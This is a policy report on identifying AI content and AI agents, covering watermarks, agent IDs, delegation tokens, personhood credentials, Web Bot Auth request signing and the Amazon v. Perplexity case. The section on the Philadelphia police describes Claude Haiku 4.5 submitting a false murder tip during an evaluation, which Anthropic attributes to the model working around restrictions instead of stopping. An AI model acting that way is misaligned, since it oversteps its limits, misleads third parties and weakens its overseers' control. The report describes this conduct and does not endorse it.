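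There is no agreed threshold either for how much AI editing a detector should flag. Desai and colleagues used benchmarks that count any human text passed through an AI model as AI prose, and in the lightest examples the model had changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. By the benchmarks' definition, the best model identified 81 per cent of texts with human ideas and AI prose.

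Watermarking uses yet another criterion, the number of words the model chose. A translation by Claude carries the full mark even if a person wrote every sentence of the original, although the EU's guidelines do not require marks on translations. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own releases could end up with an AI signature on them.

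Suppose a lawyer writes a 3,000-word brief and asks Claude to correct only the grammar. The watermark would probably be too sparse to detect, and Pangram might well classify the brief as human-written, but the benchmarks would count it as AI-written. Judge Baylson's order would still require the lawyer to disclose the use of AI.

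## Proposals and trials of identification for AI agents

Watermarks and detectors work on content, but an AI agent's most important output may be an action, such as placing an order or submitting a form. To make such actions identifiable, researchers and engineers have proposed agent identifiers, which are credentials that show a website or a person that an AI agent is acting and, in some versions, whom it is acting for.

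### Why agents strain rules written for chatbots

A chatbot usually talks to one person in a window that its operator controls, so the operator can put a notice there. The person who sends out an agent knows that it is AI, but the third parties it deals with may not. An agent planning a weekend away might contact an airline, a hotel and a restaurant, and its maker controls none of their screens.

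Agents also tend to use ordinary browsers and their users' own accounts. When Perplexity's Comet shops on Amazon, it appears to Amazon as a logged-in customer. California's bot law covers automated accounts, which probably doesn't include an account that its owner mostly uses by hand.

Sometimes nobody is there to read a disclosure. A user may leave an agent running overnight, and a hotel's booking system can accept the agent's reservation without any staff. In such cases, the disclosure must be readable by software and stay on record for anyone who investigates later.

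Lawmakers must also decide whether automation or AI should trigger the duty. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that not all non-human activity online comes from AI agents. Search engines have long used automated programs to read web pages, so a duty triggered by automation would cover them too. A duty triggered by AI avoids this, but a website usually can't tell whether a language model is behind a request.

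### Four things an agent could disclose

If a customer named Ana tells an agent to buy winter boots for no more than $150, the agent could disclose four things to the shop.

| Disclosure | In Ana's case | What the shop could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | Software is placing this order | Apply its rules for automated visitors |
| Which system it is | A particular company's shopping agent, and which copy of it | Report a fault to the maker, or refuse a faulty version |
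| On whose behalf it acts | Ana, or a customer whom the company can trace | Know who owes the money |
| What it is permitted to do | Buy boots today for up to $150 | Refuse an order for $900 |

A shop that knows only that an AI is placing an order cannot tell whether the customer agreed to spend $900. If the shop has proof that the customer agreed, it may not care whether a person or software clicked the button. Most of the disclosure rules described so far require only a statement that AI is involved, though the European Commission also wants agents to reveal whom they act for.

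One way to identify an AI agent is to publish a hash of its model's files, but two agents built from the same release have the same hash, according to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). If 10,000 customers run that release, the hash narrows the search for a misbehaving agent only to those 10,000. The paper therefore favours identifiers that each agent's operator generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central company issuing them.

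### Identifiers, delegation and proof of personhood

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, which could be as small as one chat session, its own identifier. They compare this to aviation, where each Boeing 747 has its own identity in addition to the information that applies to all 747s. They propose identifiers because people often lack the information they need to decide whether and how to deal with an AI system. They think identifiers are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, such as when it moves money or contacts real people.

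Identifiers also help after something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the process IDs that let an operating system restrict one program without stopping the others. An investigator could likewise trace an incident to one agent and act against that agent alone. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that governments could use identifiers to count the agents operating in high-risk settings, which nobody can do reliably if agents look like people.

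Chan and colleagues expect businesses to demand more information as agents take on more complex work. A service that deals only with agents could require an identifier before any exchange. This would be harder for a service that also has human visitors, presumably because an agent without an identifier could pass as a human.

Identifying an agent does not show that anyone authorised it. South and colleagues (2025) address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. One credential identifies Ana, another describes her agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the agent may do. The shop can check the token and refuse the $900 order. South and colleagues want each action to be traceable to an accountable person. But the scheme works only if the shop accepts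 such tokens, and it does not stop an agent from logging in with Ana's password.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes letting people prove that they are human, rather than identifying AI agents, because AI can increasingly imitate people. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would give each person no more than one credential. The holder could show a website that they have one without revealing their name, and two websites could not match their records to find out that they share a visitor.

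If a site allows one account per credential, someone who wants 1,000 fake accounts needs the credentials of 1,000 people. The obvious weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. Ana could also give hers to her agent, which would show that a real person is behind the order but not that a person is typing. Adler and colleagues consider this a useful way to vouch for agents.

### How a signed web request works

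The proposal closest to everyday use is Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The main specification is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Major works for Google. A signed request goes through four steps:

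1. The operator of the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends. It attaches the signature, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks that it matches the signature. It can store the key, so later requests need no fetching.
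4. The website decides what to do. It can admit the agent, limit how many requests it makes, show it different content or block it.

A website can also turn away an unsigned request and ask the visitor to send it again with a signature.

A signature improves on the user-agent string that Amazon asked Perplexity to use, because any program can copy another program's string. Websites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome, has an honest reason to present itself as Chromium. A separate signature lets it do that and still identify itself. Other existing methods are clumsy. An internet address is weak evidence of who is using it, because cloud companies rent addresses to many customers, and agreeing on a secret password with every website is impractical.

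The specification is still a draft, and the text may change before it becomes a standard. The working group adopted it and issued its first version on 1 September 2026.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. In Ana's case, the shop would learn that the request came through, say, Perplexity's software, but not that Ana sent it or that her limit was $150.

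A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a machine-readable card with the agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. The shop would learn more about the agent, but the information would come from the operator itself.

Signatures can also be copied. If a signature covers only the website's name, the minimum required, anyone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Operators can also sign the page address and the contents. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its list and wait for each website to refresh its stored copy, which lasts a day in the specification's sample settings.

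Operators can easily hide by leaving their requests unsigned, or by abandoning one address and starting again at another. Meunier and Major say that the protocol is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They also warn that a website can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. The selection problem therefore applies here too, but signatures still help a website sort its traffic. If 600 of 1,000 suspicious visitors turn out to be signed agents that behave well, its staff have only 400 left to examine.

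Agents can also benefit from signing their requests when no law requires it. In an invented example, a website blocks 40 per cent of unsigned agents as suspicious but only 5 per cent of signed ones. An agent with 100 tasks there finishes 95 if it signs and 60 if it doesn't. On a website that blocks every agent it recognises, the agent finishes none if it signs and still finishes 60 if it doesn't. Signing should therefore spread among websites that welcome agents and achieve least where the owner wants to keep them out.

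### Whether deployed agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including chat tools with agent features, browser agents and agents for businesses. Most did not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI. The researchers relied largely on public documents, so they would have counted an agent as not disclosing if it identified itself but its maker didn't mention this. Even so, few makers seem to consider disclosure worth advertising.

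Some operators have started signing their agents' requests. OpenAI announced in 2025 that its ChatGPT agent does so. Meunier and Major mention that some deployed agents still use an older signature format, which means companies adopted the method before engineers had settled the details. Counting signed requests would not measure compliance, because nobody knows how many unsigned requests come from agents.

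Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a website can force an agent to identify itself. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that its AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray. The string Amazon wanted Comet to send would have let the store identify and block the assistant, so complying could only have hurt Perplexity.

The trial court that first sided with Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook had withdrawn a company's access to its site. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter counted as unauthorised, even though Facebook users had willingly given it their passwords.

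The Ninth Circuit thought Comet was different. Its assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the ruling as quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The judges attributed the access to the user because they considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

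The judges stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not settle whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Comet works through a browser on the customer's own computer, but the result might differ for an agent that browses from its maker's data centre, because the maker would look more like the party gaining access. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine what each provider does and to treat it as the responsible party once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

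If Amazon relied on its terms of service instead, the duty would fall on its customers, who would struggle to meet it. Ana may have agreed to terms that require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity decides what Comet sends to the site. She probably doesn't know how her browser identifies itself and cannot easily change it. Amazon would also have to act against people who are trying to buy from it.

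### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam.

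CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world effect. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

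If Claude had signed its request, the website could have rejected the form automatically, but only if the site checked signatures and had a policy on agents. A police tip page may well lack both the check and the policy. The tip ended up as spam anyway, so a signature would have given the police little protection.

A signed record would have given them a name, and anyone who looked at it in July could have contacted Anthropic that week. But people rarely search through spam for something to investigate, so the identifier would have helped mainly if the tip had got through and a detective had wasted a day on it.

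Even the name might not have given the police enough proof. Web Bot Auth does not require a signature to cover the contents of a form. A minimal signature would be good evidence that Anthropic's agent had visited the site, but not that it wrote this tip. For important submissions, such as police tips and payments, a website would have to require the signature to cover the contents too.

An identifier also would not have made Anthropic review its own tests sooner, because the company already knew which model it was running and on whose behalf. All 81 days passed before the police heard of the matter. An identifier can only give the company a second way to find out, through a complaint from outside.

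A limit on what the agent could do would have been more useful. If the test software had let Claude read pages but not submit forms, the tip would not have left Anthropic. The limit would have to be in the software, not just in the instructions, because Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Police tip forms presumably give software no way to identify itself, so an agent that fills one in appears to be a person. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes Claude submitting a false tip in this way. Police cannot solve the problem by requiring names, because a witness to a murder may come forward only if they can stay anonymous. Personhood credentials are designed for this situation, since they would let a witness prove that they are human without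 revealing who they are. But a frightened witness might not trust the technology, and people also send false tips.

### Privacy

People can browse most online shops today without giving their names, but those who use agents would lose that privacy if every agent had to name its user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role rather than one person, because websites could use a personal key to track that person. With a company key, a shop would learn that a request came through Perplexity, and a court could order Perplexity to reveal the customer if something went wrong.

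This is a reasonable compromise, but it works best for customers of large companies. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, a key that signs only their requests identifies them even if it carries no name. The compromise also leaves the company holding records of everything its customers do through the agent. Signing is optional under Web Bot Auth, so people can avoid these drawbacks for now. That would change if a law required signatures or if most websites refused visitors without one.

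Identifiers also help attackers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that criminals could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users. A dishonest shop that recognised an agent with a known weakness could show it a page written to exploit that weakness. This is a good reason to reveal an agent's exact version only to parties that need it. It does not justify abandoning identifiers, just as the risk of a scammer learning which bank a shopper uses does not justify making banks anonymous.

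### Blocking identified agents to shut out rivals

According to Mondaq, Perplexity argues that Amazon sued to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell customers extra items. The argument is plausible, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable boots has little reason to consider sponsored listings. The appeals court had some sympathy, holding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

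Goldman accepts that websites need the power to exclude some software to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and he asks why the law should not support those wishes.

A law requiring AI agents to identify themselves would be fairer if it also barred websites from refusing an identified agent merely because a competitor made it. Websites could still refuse agents for fraud or excessive traffic. With this protection, agents would lose much less by identifying themselves, so a modest penalty for failing to do so could be enough.

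Such a law would be hard to enforce, because a website that wanted to keep out a rival could blame excessive traffic, and a regulator would need the website's technical records to prove otherwise. Websites also have some claim to decide whom they serve, and agents that never look at advertisements may use services that advertisements pay for. Charging agents for access could meet that objection, but only if the website could recognise them.

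### Control by a few gatekeepers

Websites can have signatures checked by a proxy, a service that handles traffic before it reaches them. Cloudflare runs such a service for many websites, so its default setting for unfamiliar agents could determine which new companies can operate across much of the web. Cloudflare also employs one of the two people writing the specification.

The engineers who planned the working group wanted it to avoid creating new choke points. The design therefore lets any operator with a web address, whether a start-up or Google, publish a key and sign its requests on the same terms, without prior arrangement with the websites it visits or approval from a third party.

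Websites can still refuse an agent that has a valid signature. If a shop accepts ten well-known agents and blocks the rest, an eleventh company gains nothing from signing its agent, and it cannot build a reputation without access. Proxies could ease this by admitting unfamiliar signed agents at a low request rate and raising the limit as they behave well. A regulator could require large proxies to publish the rules they apply.

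Personhood credentials also have gatekeepers, because an issuer can refuse someone. If a government were the only issuer, people without papers could lose access to ordinary websites. Having several issuers reduces each one's power but weakens the limit on fake accounts. If five issuers each gave every person one credential, someone who wanted 1,000 accounts would need the help of only 200 people instead of 1,000.
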